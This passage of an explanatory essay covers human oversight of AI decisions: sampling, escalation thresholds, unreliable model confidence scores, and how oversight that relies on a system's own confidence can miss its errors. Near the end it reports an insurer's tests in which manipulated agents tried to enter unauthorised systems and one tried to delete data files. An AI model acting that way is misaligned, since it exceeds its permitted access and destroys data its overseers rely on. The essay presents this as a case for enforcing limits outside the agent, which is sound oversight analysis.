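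At the benefits agency, that person could be the official who decided that 2% was a large enough sample, but this works only if the agency records who made the choice and why. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that sets standards for the financial system, took a similar position in its June 2026 draft guidance on AI. It wrote that institutions and individuals keep ultimate accountability even when machines do most of the monitoring.

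Moral responsibility does not guarantee compensation. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have addressed problems of evidence in civil claims about AI, and has planned no replacement. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, will help some people who suffer injury or property damage. They don't cover someone whose only loss from a wrongful refusal is financial. That person would generally have to show that the agency acted unlawfully or carelessly, but the agency holds the records of how it chose its sample and what it did about alarms.

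### Approving some cases and sampling the rest

Most organisations can have people approve the risky decisions and review a random sample of the others.

The benefits system makes 200 errors a day, 110 of them in its 1,000 low-confidence decisions. Twelve handlers could review those 1,000 decisions for approval, at five minutes each. If reviewers catch half the errors, the twelve would prevent 55 a day, while 119 handlers reviewing every decision would prevent 100. The mixed design therefore prevents more than half as many errors with about a tenth of the staff.

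An organisation can calculate which cases to hand over. A check is worth its cost if

chance of error × h × d > cost of a check

With the earlier figures, the tax office should hand over any refund decision with more than a 21% chance of being wrong, and the prescribing service should do the same for any prescription with more than a 0.08% chance, or about one in 1,200. *READY or Not* (2026) traces such rules to Chow's early work on when an automatic classifier should decline to answer. It also recommends choosing the threshold on one set of cases and testing it on another, since a threshold can work well on the cases used to set it but worse on others.

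The prescribing service's threshold requires more precision than a confidence score is likely to have. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested whether language models hand over the right cases, and found that most misjudged their own accuracy. Four models were overconfident in 75–92% of test conditions, while two others were mostly underconfident. Larger models in the same family sometimes misjudged their accuracy more. Stronger models were available in late 2026, but an organisation would still need to test its own system before trusting its confidence scores.

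Handing a case to a person can also influence that person's decisions. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians missed more diagnoses and treatments if they learned that an AI model had declined to answer than if they had no model. It also cites research showing that declining to answer can harm patients with less common conditions, even when a model's confidence scores look accurate on average.

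### When the system chooses which cases people see

The FSB's June draft gave several examples of when people might take over a case, such as when a system reports low confidence or when software detects frustration in a customer's messages. In *Response to Consultation*, dated 21 July, Shankar S objected that this kind of oversight depends on the system it is supposed to check. A confidence score is the system's assessment of itself, so "a system that is confidently wrong will not summon its own supervisor".

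At the benefits agency, 90 of the 200 daily errors are in decisions with high confidence scores, which the 12 handlers never see. If an update raised the error rate in those decisions from 1% to 3%, there would be 270 such errors a day, but the handlers would receive no more files than before.

Shankar S proposes asking whether three parts of any form of oversight are independent of the system: the trigger for human attention, the information the overseer receives, and the means of stopping or overruling the system. If any of them is not, the organisation should treat the oversight arrangement as part of the system and compensate for the weakness. Shankar S adds that if many banks use the same underlying model, a flaw in its confidence scores could cause them all to miss errors at the same time.

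The objection is a convincing argument against relying on confidence scores alone, but not against using them at all. Informative scores can still help people find errors with little effort, though an organisation has to check that its scores are informative. In *System Switch* (2026), fast AI models handed some of their decisions to a slower one. Handing over the least confident decisions worked better than handing over random ones only for models whose confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It gave no advantage for the two most accurate models that had no special training for the task, so an accurate system can still be poor at identifying its own mistakes.

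A random sample lets the agency check the system's decisions without relying on the system's own confidence ratings. If the agency also reviews a random 200 of the 9,000 high-confidence decisions each day, the sample will contain an average of six errors after the update, up from two before it. The reviewers need the original payslips, because a summary by the system would repeat its misreadings. The agency also needs a way to block payments that doesn't go through the AI software.

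Fixed rules are another independent trigger, as long as the facts they use don't come from the AI system. The FSB's draft suggested human approval for transactions above a certain value. Ramasamy S, another respondent, proposed technical limits on what an agent may do without human approval, and warned that a chain of low-risk steps can add up to a high-risk action. MSP Advisory wanted firms to write down permitted and prohibited actions, hard limits and escalation triggers before deployment. A firm that could not do so would have to restrict the system to less important work.

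The final guidance came out on 15 October 2026. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) explains that the practices are voluntary and describes a case study from the guidance. A life insurer found during tests that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. This is a good reason to enforce limits outside the agent, where manipulating the agent can't change them.

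### Loosening in stages and tightening again

An organisation that starts with full approval can relax it as evidence accumulates, as Utah does with its prescribing pilots. How much evidence it needs depends on the error rate at which checking should stop. Lijo calculates that a worker who should stop checking at an error rate of 0.85% needs 352 checked drafts in a row without an error. The prescribing service's threshold is about 0.08%, and its approvers notice only half the errors, so it would need about 7,200 prescriptions with no error found. At 10,000 prescriptions a day, it could collect these in a day, though a longer period would include a wider range of patients. But the service's actual error rate is 0.2%, so approvers would find about seven errors in 7,200 prescriptions, and full approval would have to continue.

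Loosening oversight should require more evidence than tightening it. In Lijo's model, a worker who believes the system is ten times more accurate than it is loses 33.5 minutes a task, including losses from the extra errors. A worker who believes it is ten times less accurate loses seven minutes on unnecessary checks.

The FSB's draft also recommended defining triggers for moving between forms of oversight. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests measures that could serve as triggers, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch and the time they take per case. It also compares how often they overrule the system with how often the system is wrong. The prescribing service could return to full approval if any of these things happened:

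- the provider changed the software or the list of drugs
- an alarm showed a lasting rise in the override rate
- reviewers caught fewer than half of the planted errors
- the system's output seriously harmed a patient

Tightening oversight requires enough staff as well as triggers. If the benefits agency has moved from 119 approvers to 20 reviewers, those 20 can approve at most 1,680 files a day at five minutes each, fewer than half of the roughly 4,000 refusals. The agency would have to decide beforehand whose cases come first, as it would for a return to manual work.
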